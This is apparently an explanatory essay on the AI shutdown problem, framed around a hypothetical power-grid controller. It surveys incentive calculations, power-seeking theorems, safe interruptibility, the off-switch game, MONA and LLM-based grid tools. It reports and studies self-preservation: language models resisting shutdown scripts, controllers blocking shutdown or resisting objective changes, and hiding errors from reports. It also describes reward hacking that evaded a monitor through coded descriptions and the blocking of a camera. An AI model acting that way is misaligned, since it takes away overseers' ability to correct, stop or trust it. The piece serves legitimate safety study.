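| Days the controller runs | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Days the controller runs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (never blocks) |
| Days the lights stay on, with a backup 95% as good | 0.99 | 97.51 | 100 | 2.49 |
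| Days the lights stay on, with an equal backup | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 0 (never blocks) |

None of the rows involves fear. The same optimiser would give up 49 days of reward for blocking, or none, depending on the discount factor and on what the reward counts.

The example assumes that a blocking action exists. A controller that can only send orders to power stations and substations has no button like the coffee robot's, but a national controller would also plan outages. If it scheduled maintenance on the backup for the week when engineers planned to switch to it, that routine order would delay its own shutdown. The penalty for doing this might be very small, so even a threshold of 2.49 is not reassuring.

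The controller's model must also include the connection between the action and the shutdown. The agents in the L2RPN competitions worked in a simulator that contained lines, generators and customers but no engineers who could shut the agents down, so no amount of searching there would have shown them that delaying maintenance keeps an agent running.

Finally, the planning horizon has to be long. It is about 100 days in the top row of the table. With the same γ of 0.99 but the L2RPN simulator's five-minute steps, it is a little over eight hours, and a 1% daily risk of shutdown makes blocking worth less than two minutes of reward. But a short horizon does less to weaken the incentive to block when shutdown is imminent. If γ is 0.5 per day and engineers are certain to switch the controller off tonight, blocking is worth a full day of reward, about 50 times as much as when the daily risk is 1%.

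### The replies from LeCun and Zador

LeCun began his answer to Russell by arguing that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This is nearly right for coffee. Bostrom notes that an agent told to make 32 paperclips might keep checking its count, as long as checking carried no penalty. A robot that was 99% sure it had delivered the right coffee could likewise gain up to 0.01 by staying on to check. But the job of running a grid is never finished. After a thousand days, the controller in the example faces the same future as on its first morning, and its threshold for blocking is still 49.75.

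LeCun also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and compared this to building a car without brakes. In the example, a penalty of 50 for blocking would be enough if it applied to every kind of blocking, including a maintenance order issued at a convenient time. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that designers could write in all the caveats, and said they have strong economic reasons to deploy AI before they get it right.

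LeCun also argued that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, as he said Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought this case supported his own side, since Facebook had first put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Omohundro's example of the chess robot and checkers raises a further difficulty. Suppose engineers plan to change the controller's objective tomorrow to give more weight to cost, and the controller predicts that it would then score only 0.9 a day, instead of 1, by its present objective. With γ at 0.99, accepting the change is worth 1 + 0.9 × 99, or 90.1, compared with 100 for refusing it. The controller would give up as much as 9.9 days of reward to keep its old objective. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify their firmware directly.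 That is true if the controller cannot interfere with the update.

He also pointed out that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. Engineers could cut a grid controller's power or its communication lines, but this might black out the country unless a backup was ready.

LeCun's last suggestion was to build a second machine only to neutralise a dangerous one. He expected it to win every time if the two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought Russell might worry that the defenders would have weapons and could also have misaligned goals. LeCun compared them to police with authority over AI systems only. The grid's protection relays are a modest precedent, but they would not detect an attempt to avoid shutdown.

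Zador disputed the claim that switching off the human is the best plan. He said that other people would probably retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best policy in the problem as he had defined it, and that designers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. In the grid example, Zador's objection means that c is large. A large c is plausible for killing people, but much less so for postponing a test of the backup.

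LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Otherwise, he said, it would be hard to explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. In the table, the strength of an instrumental goal ranges from nothing to nearly 50 days of reward for the same machine, which suggests that it varies too much for a general rule.

His most useful objection was that AI systems in 2019 optimised an objective during training and then carried out the task without regard to it. This still describes a grid agent with fixed weights, which doesn't calculate the value of blocking a shutdown before it acts. But training could make it block shutdowns without that calculation. If engineers sometimes shut the agent down during training, and some of its orders happened to make a shutdown less likely, runs with those orders would last longer and collect more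 reward. The learning algorithm would then make those orders more probable.

Bengio concluded that the disagreement was ultimately about whether people could align machines with human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not, because of the possible consequences of failure.

### How far the result generalises

Russell's example concerns a single objective in a single setting. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how many objectives would make self-protection the best policy. They defined a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

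POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of ½, because the agent receives only that one state's reward forever, and that reward averages ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

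They then counted reward functions by rearranging the rewards among the states. Suppose a far-sighted controller can end up switched off or in any of three lasting patterns of operation, and the four outcomes have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the controller does best by staying on in the other 18. With nine patterns of operation, it would do best by staying on in 90% of cases. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many environments where shutdown is permanent, agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid it under most reward functions.

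The percentages depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If "on" and "off" are just two outcomes with random values, the odds are even. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this dependence to draw the opposite conclusion from the theorem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing only something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could object that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but Thorstad replies that we could then infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

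He also objects that most rearrangements of an agent's values are irrelevant to what that agent does. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob or blackmail her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't matter because he could not easily have ended up with them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Engineers don't need to count a dispatch program's possible objectives, because they can read the actual one and work out its threshold.

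A learned controller is harder to assess. Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to a much wider range of decision rules in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that even the extended results describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about a particular agent. It also cites a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that an agent which learns any of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Compatibility with training is a weak test, as the grid example shows. If no backup ever takes over during training, "keep the lights on while I run" and "keep the lights on under any operator" receive exactly the same reward.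 In use, the first gives a threshold of 49.75 and the second, with an equal backup, gives zero. *The Veto Variable* adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, and leaves open whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as a cost.

Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most of his argument concerns the much larger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found some tendency to keep options open, but argued that disempowering people might close options off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. These points are less reassuring for a grid,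 where a controller could do serious harm by resisting a single shutdown in a storm. Unless its designers give it other values, the controller also has nothing like the concern for fairness and welfare that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea of convergence but argues that its predictive value is limited. In many situations, no useful measure of power ranks an agent's options, so knowing that the agent seeks power doesn't help predict its choice. According to the paper, predictions should be better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Two ordinary dispatch plans probably can't be ranked by power, but permanent shutdown is easier to rank because it leaves the controller with no options.

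A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley avoids the problem of counting goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains it with a shutdown button that an agent can press, leave alone or try to stop others from pressing. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences meet several conditions, such as transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). He proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what would happen if the button were pressed.

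One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about results, not about having tampered with the button. In the grid example, this means c is zero. A controller that lost nothing by blocking would block at a γ of 0.5, even with a backup 95% as good. It would be indifferent only if the backup were equally good or γ were 0. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that objects to tampering itself, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses to Thornley take this approach.

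Experiments on shutdown have mostly used language models. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models tested, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When asked to comply, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

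Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting problems, and the models stopped resisting. The results are consistent with the idea that an assigned task is enough to produce resistance, but these models learned from human text and may have been imitating it. Unclear instructions also seem to explain part of the effect. A maths exercise in which shutdown harms nobody can't show how a grid controller would respond to a long-term reward.

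### Goals that last only while the controller runs

An essay from Human Progress rejects the instrumental convergence argument that self-preservation follows from having goals. It builds on an earlier paper by the same author and Simon Friedrich, which argued that AI systems will not become selfish unless people let them evolve by blind natural selection. The essay argues that organisms pursue their goals persistently and in all circumstances because those goals all trace back to the survival of genes, whereas a machine's goals can be narrower. A chess program about to deliver checkmate doesn't resist a reboot, even though it can't win if someone unplugs it.

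This doesn't contradict Omohundro, because the two claims describe different machines. An ordinary chess program searches over moves on a board. It has no action that protects its power supply, its model doesn't include a plug, and it looks no further ahead than the end of the game. Under the assumptions of the grid example, it should be indifferent to a reboot. Omohundro's robot acts in the world, can predict what the roboticist will do, and counts every future game toward its goal.

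For more capable systems, the essay recommends goals that are always conditional and limited in time. A system should pursue its task "only while you are running and subject at all times to further instructions". Engineers would still have to turn this into an objective. The obvious way to write "only while you are running" is to award 1 for each day the controller runs, but that objective, shown in the top row of the table, gives the controller the strongest reason to block shutdown.

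Designers could instead score the controller on its average performance per day of running. If it scores 1 every day, blocking shutdown would gain it nothing, because its average is 1 whenever engineers stop it. But suppose it expects nine days at 1 followed by a stormy day at 0.5. Its average will be 0.95 if it works through the storm and 1 if engineers switch it off beforehand, so it would have reason to invite shutdown just when the country needs it.

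A time limit works better. If the controller counts only the next 30 days, without discounting, blocking is worth 30 and not blocking is worth 26.03. The threshold falls from 49.75 to about 4, and it keeps falling as the end of the term approaches. With a one-day term, the threshold is zero. The limit has to apply to what the controller counts, not just to its contract. If engineers renew the term every month and the controller includes the expected renewals in its calculation, it will again be planning over a long horizon.

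The condition about further instructions resembles an example of Thorstad's. His dog picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. Without the request the dog prefers to eat it, but its preference can be different once asked. A controller could similarly prefer to keep running until someone tells it to stop, and then stop. It would obey the instruction, but it could still benefit from never receiving it. If there is a 1% chance each night that engineers order a shutdown, and the controller earns reward only while it runs, then preventing the order is worth the same 49.75 as blocking the shutdown. The controller might prevent the order by leaving its own errors out of its reports.

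The essay also suggests a clause that sets the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown or reprogramming. If the clause always worked, resistance would earn nothing, compared with 50.25 for letting the engineers decide. But the clause would apply only when the system recognised an action as resistance. If the system missed slightly more than half of the attempts, and blocking had no other downside, the controller would still do better on average by resisting.

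## Which limits keep a controller's aims narrow

A clause that cancels the reward for resisting shutdown works only if the system detects the resistance. Other limits take effect earlier, by leaving the controller with no reason to resist, no means of resisting or no information about the people who could switch it off. Limits can therefore narrow a controller's goal, actions, knowledge or planning horizon.

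| What is narrow | Example on a grid | What it rules out | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep frequency near 50 hertz | Unrelated aims pursued for their own sake | Adding cost or carbon emissions to the objective |
| Actions | Switch lines and substations only | Trading, sending messages, cancelling staff accounts | Market trading, dealing with neighbouring operators |
| Knowledge | Line flows and generator output, but nothing about staff | Planning around the people who can switch it off | Cyber defence, predicting other firms' bids |
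| Horizon | Count only the next four hours | Giving up reward today to keep running next year | Maintenance planned over years |

### Why a narrow goal protects least

A goal can concern a single number without limiting how the controller reaches it. Suppose a controller's only goal is to keep the grid's frequency within 0.1 hertz of 50 hertz. Sudden changes in demand make this harder, so the controller would benefit from refusing to connect new factories, or from stopping engineers who want to replace it with a less accurate system. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot had equally narrow goals, and both had reason to resist being switched off.

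A narrow goal can also be the wrong one. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent at every five-minute step for the spare capacity on its power lines. The reward accounted for supply to customers only indirectly, because the run ended and the agent could earn nothing more if any customer lost power.

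This works as long as each step adds points. Suppose a designer instead deducted 1 point per step for running costs and 1,000 for a blackout. A week has 2,016 steps, so an agent that kept the grid running all week would score −2,016, while an agent that caused a blackout on the first step would score −1,001. A good optimiser would therefore cause the blackout immediately. Raising the penalty to 3,000 would fix this for a one-week run but not for a four-week run, which has 8,064 steps.

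Game-playing agents have found loopholes of this kind. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions one that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Zetto and colleagues' tree search is a less clear case, because it did badly with the elaborate reward but may not have been exploiting a loophole.

### Few actions and little knowledge

Limits on actions can hold even if the controller would benefit from resisting them. Subramanian and colleagues' agent controlled a simulated grid with 14 substations. At each step it could choose one of 112 substation configurations, but it could not give orders to generators, spend money or send messages. Its small changes could still combine to produce more than 23 million topologies, some of which might split the grid into separate parts. Engineers therefore have to list the permitted actions and also limit what those actions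 can do in combination.

In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call limits on actions a sensible precaution, but warn that in the real world there are usually many ways to do the same thing. Limits are easier to set on grid equipment, because engineers can list every circuit breaker and set a permitted range for every generator, but they can't list everything a controller might persuade an operator to do.

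Subramanian and colleagues wanted their agent only to advise. They considered it undesirable to make an algorithm responsible for critical infrastructure, and thought one could not be made dependable enough in the foreseeable future. In their test, the agent found a way to keep the grid running in 965 of 1,000 simulated weeks, compared with 297 if nobody changed anything. But it had between 14 and 40 attempts at each week and needed only one success. That is a reasonable test for an adviser, because an operator can reject its bad suggestions, but an autonomous controller would get only one attempt.

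The same agent also had very limited knowledge. It received 324 numbers, such as voltages, power flows and the status of each line, and it had no memory of earlier steps. None of these numbers described an engineer or an off switch. Training in a simulator can give similar protection. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained there has no incentive to use real-world features that the simulator leaves out. Developers have good reason to make simulators more realistic, but doing so reduces this protection.

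### The work that widens them

Trading in the market would expand what the controller can do and what it knows. NESO already pays power stations to change their output. A controller that did this itself would need authority to spend money, and it would do better if it could predict each owner's price.

A controller that could only submit bids could also use them to send messages to other bidders. Farquhar and colleagues trained two agents, each with a limit on what it should pay, to bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents never settled on this, and the researchers call the experiment inconclusive. But during training the agents tried several ways to reveal their limits to each other, including through the bids themselves. In one scheme, an agent with a high limit opened at 0.0001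 and an agent with a low limit opened at 0.01.

A controller that deals with neighbouring operators would also exchange requests, promises and warnings, and the effects of these depend on how people respond. Engineers could restrict the controller to standard messages, such as a request for 300 MW between two and four o'clock. Staff would then have to handle anything unusual, and unusual requests are most likely in an emergency.

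Maintenance is a reason to lengthen a controller's time horizon. Taking a line out of service costs money now, because more expensive plants have to replace the power it carried, while the benefit may come years later. A controller that counted only costs and benefits in the next four hours would postpone every repair.

Cyber defence probably loosens the limit on what a controller knows the most. To detect an intruder, the controller needs a model of its own servers, the accounts that can give it orders and the normal behaviour of the staff who use them. It must also be able to cancel accounts and cut connections to stop the intruder. An intruder and an engineer might use the same command to shut the controller down, so a defence that blocks the intruder could also block the engineer. Designers can reduce this risk by giving cyber defence to a separate system that has no part in balancing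 the grid.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Even a controller with no model of its engineers could learn to avoid them if it keeps learning while it works. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them inside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot therefore gets less reward outside than its designers intended, so it may learn to stay indoors.

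Their solution uses an interruption mechanism that temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action, as if the agent had chosen differently. The learning rule must then keep these forced actions from changing what the agent learns about its task.

A numerical example from their paper, adapted here to an invented grid setting, shows why the learning rule matters. A controller can run the grid cautiously and receive a reward of 0.9 at every step, without anyone intervening. It can also run the grid cheaply for a reward of 1 per step, but from the second step engineers override it half the time, and an overridden step earns no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the cautious method is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5), or 1.8. The cheap method would be worth 2 without interruptions, so the controller should prefer it.

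Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, learn a value Q for each action in each state. After an action a in state s, which earns a reward r and leads to state s′, they update that value as follows:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

α sets the size of the update. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, even if engineers forced the agent to take another, so it still values the cheap method at 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 2. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took next. Half the time the controller continues, which is worth 2, and half the time the engineers override it, which is worth at most 1 because that step earns nothing. This makes the cheap method worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.75. Because this is less than 1.8, Sarsa learns the cautious method and avoids the engineers. Orseau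 and Armstrong correct this with a variant, Safe Sarsa, whose update uses the action the agent would have chosen by itself.

Safe interruptibility is one approach to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown by authorised people. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from an institute that studies AI risk, describes the approach as new. It also suits a controller with cyber defences, because designers can make the interruption mechanism respond only to a digitally signed message.

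The proof holds only if designers have written a correct reward, there is a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Designers could allow that much experimentation in a simulator but not on a live grid.

The agent must also sometimes explore without interruption, so the button cannot work every time at first. In one version of the proof, the button works after t steps with probability 1 − c / log t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1 and each step takes five minutes, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, or nine and a half years. A smaller c would make the button more reliable but slow the agent's exploration.

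It is also unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's decision rule directly. Van der Sar and colleagues list several policy-based methods that researchers have used for grid control, and Subramanian and colleagues' agent used one. But a grid agent whose weights are fixed before use avoids the problem because it can't learn from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong say that engineers can add the mechanism to such an agent after training.

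Planned shutdowns are harder because the controller has to prepare for them. If engineers intend to take over at two in the morning, they want the controller to leave the grid in a safe condition first, but an agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again won't do that. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### A controller that is unsure what its operators want

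Safe interruptibility makes an agent disregard interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead give it a reason to welcome them. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the action's value to the human is U, and π(U) is the probability that she allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is

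Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of the better alternative, either acting immediately or switching off. If Δ is positive, the robot asks.

Suppose a grid controller estimates that changing the topology overnight has a 90% chance of saving £30,000 and a 10% chance of costing £100,000 because of work that only the operator knows about. The expected value of acting immediately is £27,000 − £10,000, or £17,000. If the operator always decides correctly, the expected value of asking her first is £27,000, because she stops the change when it would lose money. Asking is therefore worth £10,000 more than acting immediately, which gives the controller a reason to leave its off switch alone.

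If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking her is worth 27,000 − 37,000e. This is still better than acting immediately if she is wrong less than 27% of the time. But if more data reduces the chance of the bad outcome to 1%, the controller will ask only if her error rate is below about 3%. If the controller becomes certain that the change is good, any chance that she is wrong makes asking worse than acting immediately.

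Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. They also show that designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then be unable to choose useful actions. Extra uncertainty does more harm as the number of options grows, which is a serious drawback on a grid with tens of thousands of topology actions.

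Later work changes the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original's assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to any pattern of either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

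Two of the game's other assumptions matter more for a grid. The first is that waiting for an answer does no harm. In the example, a controller would act without asking even a perfect operator if the delay cost more than £10,000, and during the Iberian blackout there was hardly time to ask. The game is a better model of outage planning than of such emergencies. The second assumption is that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

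The approach also replaces the controller's narrow goal with the very broad one of serving its operators' interests, whatever they are. The controller is willing to accept correction because it does not know those interests precisely.

### Short horizons with human approval

A short horizon weakens the incentive to block shutdown, but it also stops a controller from planning repairs. Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, MONA trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

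r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to take useful long-term steps, but only if the overseer expects them to be useful.

The method is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes one action so that a later one will earn a reward it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, the first two with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

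In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were not thorough, and for code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the reward for its later code was not used to train its choice of tests. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on self-written tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

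In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through how favourably it described the applicant. A monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

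The third was a simulated grid of squares called Camera Dropbox. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so the designers expected one box per run. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, but the MONA agent pushed in only one. In another test, a neural network that already blocked the camera stopped doing so after MONA training.

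On a grid, MONA could apply to outage planning. The controller would propose a repair date, and a human planner would score its likely effect over the coming years. The controller would gain nothing during training from postponing work on the backup system that might replace it, because its reward for proposing a date would not include its own later operation. It could still gain by making a bad proposal look good to the planner. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. They also say it removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour, since a system may have acquired other tendencies elsewhere.

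The planner's score must also not depend on outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. A similar mistake would be tempting on a grid, because an obvious way to check a proposed outage is to simulate the months after it. If the controller also chose the later actions in the simulation, a perfect simulator would recreate much the same incentives as ordinary training. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) rebuilt the third experiment to study how the way approval is constructed affects safety.

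Planners could also ask a more capable AI to make the estimates, but *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, warns that they would then have to worry about whether that AI's interests matched theirs.

An agent trained with MONA can do better than the expert whose judgement it learns from, but it will generally earn less reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way, because it can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Subramanian and colleagues wanted grid agents partly because such agents might suggest actions that operators don't know about. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, whose risks they considered limited.

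### Whether a narrow controller stays narrow

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that even very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Together they could do everything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing long-term goals in the world. For a grid, one service might forecast demand, another propose outages and a third check the proposals, while people chose among them. Grid operators already use software in much this way.

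In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that limiting an AI to giving advice won't last, because it has to wait for a person to act, and competitors that let their AI act will be faster and cheaper. He also thought agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

The grid gives some support to both Gwern's and Drexler's views. The Iberian blackout strengthened the case for removing people from fast decisions, as Gwern would expect. But fast decisions don't require a general agent, since a device that connects a reactor when voltage crosses a threshold acts without a person and is extremely narrow. Coordination is a stronger reason to build a general agent, because trading, maintenance and agreements with neighbours affect one another, and an operator may find a single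 system easier to manage than a dozen services that interact badly. Drexler's arrangement requires operators to give up some of that convenience.

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate, now proposes building AI with broad knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One develops theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for their uncertainty, and neither is meant to change the world. The paper suggests that such a system could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

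Bengio and LeCun disagreed publicly in February 2026 about whether AI should have goals. LeCun's 2022 design relies on them, since its agents choose actions that minimise an objective function that people have partly built in.

A Scientist AI could estimate how likely a maintenance order is to cause a blackout, but a person or a controller would still have to choose the order. If engineers had a program query it about thousands of possible orders and automatically carry out the one with the best predicted result, the two programs together would form an agent with a goal. Its planning horizon would depend on how far ahead the predictions extended.

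## Controllers built on language models trained on human text

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, so a grid controller built on one might behave in human-like ways that its task does not require. Researchers already build grid software around these models. Pinker, Zador and LeCun expect machines to lack human drives because machines did not evolve, but this reasoning holds only if nothing human went into the machine by another route. That is true of a governor, a dispatch program and an agent trained in a grid simulator, but not of a language model.

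### From human writing to an assistant

The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a language model to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training algorithm penalises each prediction by

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a control-room message begins "Voltage still climbing and nobody is picking up". A model that misses the writer's alarm might give the next word a probability of 0.1, and one that detects it might give 0.4, which cuts the penalty from 2.3 to 0.9. Training strengthens whatever internal machinery improves such predictions. Because people's emotions affect what they write, that machinery is likely to include some representation of emotion.

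After pretraining, the model has no default personality. It can imitate whoever wrote the text it receives, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. Post-training then teaches it to reply as one character, usually a helpful AI assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds that this character's traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

Developers can't specify what the character should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its research, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The performance can go wrong, as it did when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose in a two-hour conversation that it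 wanted to hack other computers, and encouraged him to leave his wife. Microsoft presumably hadn't trained it to do either.

### What GridMind leaves to its language model

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early example of grid software built on a language model. The prototype, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, answers engineers' questions in ordinary language. One part works on dispatch, and another simulates the loss of each line or transformer, as the N-1 standard requires. Both use a language model to plan the work and conventional software to do the calculations.

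| The language model | Conventional software |
|---|---|
| Interprets the engineer's request | Calculates power flows and the cheapest dispatch within the limits |
| Chooses which studies to run and in what order | Simulates each failure |
| Ranks lines by how serious their loss would be | Checks results for errors and broken limits |
| Explains the results | Stores the results and a log of changes |

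Jin and colleagues instruct the model never to make up a solver's output, and every number in its reply has to come from a stored result. They tested six language models on a standard network of 118 nodes, and all six solved the dispatch problem every time. Ranking the most critical lines left more to the model's judgement, because there was no reference answer. Five of the models listed the same top five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported 165%.

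A sample run shows what the language model can add. The solver reported success even though generation was 3,868 MW and load was 4,242 MW. The model pointed out the 374 MW gap, suggested possible causes and recommended checking the data.

In *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's feature story about the project, Kim says the system supports operators and does not replace them. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a different system, an agent that studies how a proposed connection would affect the grid. Its language model plans the work, chooses among eleven tools and gives engineering judgements, while solvers calculate the quantities and fixed rules serve as safety guardrails. The agent passed 49 of 56 scenarios in its most recent regression test.

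These precautions mostly guard against invented numbers. A language model could also give a reliable solver the wrong problem. GridMind's model can change the load at one point of the network and solve again, so engineers can explore what would happen if demand rose. In the earlier example of a shortage, a damaged line left two plants able to deliver only 750 MW of the 800 MW that customers wanted. If a language model entered the demand as 750 MW, the solver would find a plan that broke no limits and cost £45,000. Every figure in the report would come from a real calculation, but the true cost, including the penalty for unserved demand, would be £345,000. An engineer could find the edit in GridMind's log, but an autonomous controller might have carried out the plan before anyone looked.

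Whether a model takes such shortcuts could depend partly on the human patterns it has learned.

### How Anthropic found 171 emotion concepts

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 words. Most name ordinary emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate", but the list also includes "sleepy", "stubborn" and "vigilant". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Each story followed a character in the chosen state without naming that state.

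The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They ignored the first 49 tokens of each story, by which point the emotion should have become apparent, and averaged the rest. For each emotion e, they then calculated a vector

vₑ = h̄ₑ − h̄

where h̄ₑ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and h̄ is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being stories. To remove other irrelevant patterns, they also took out the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues.

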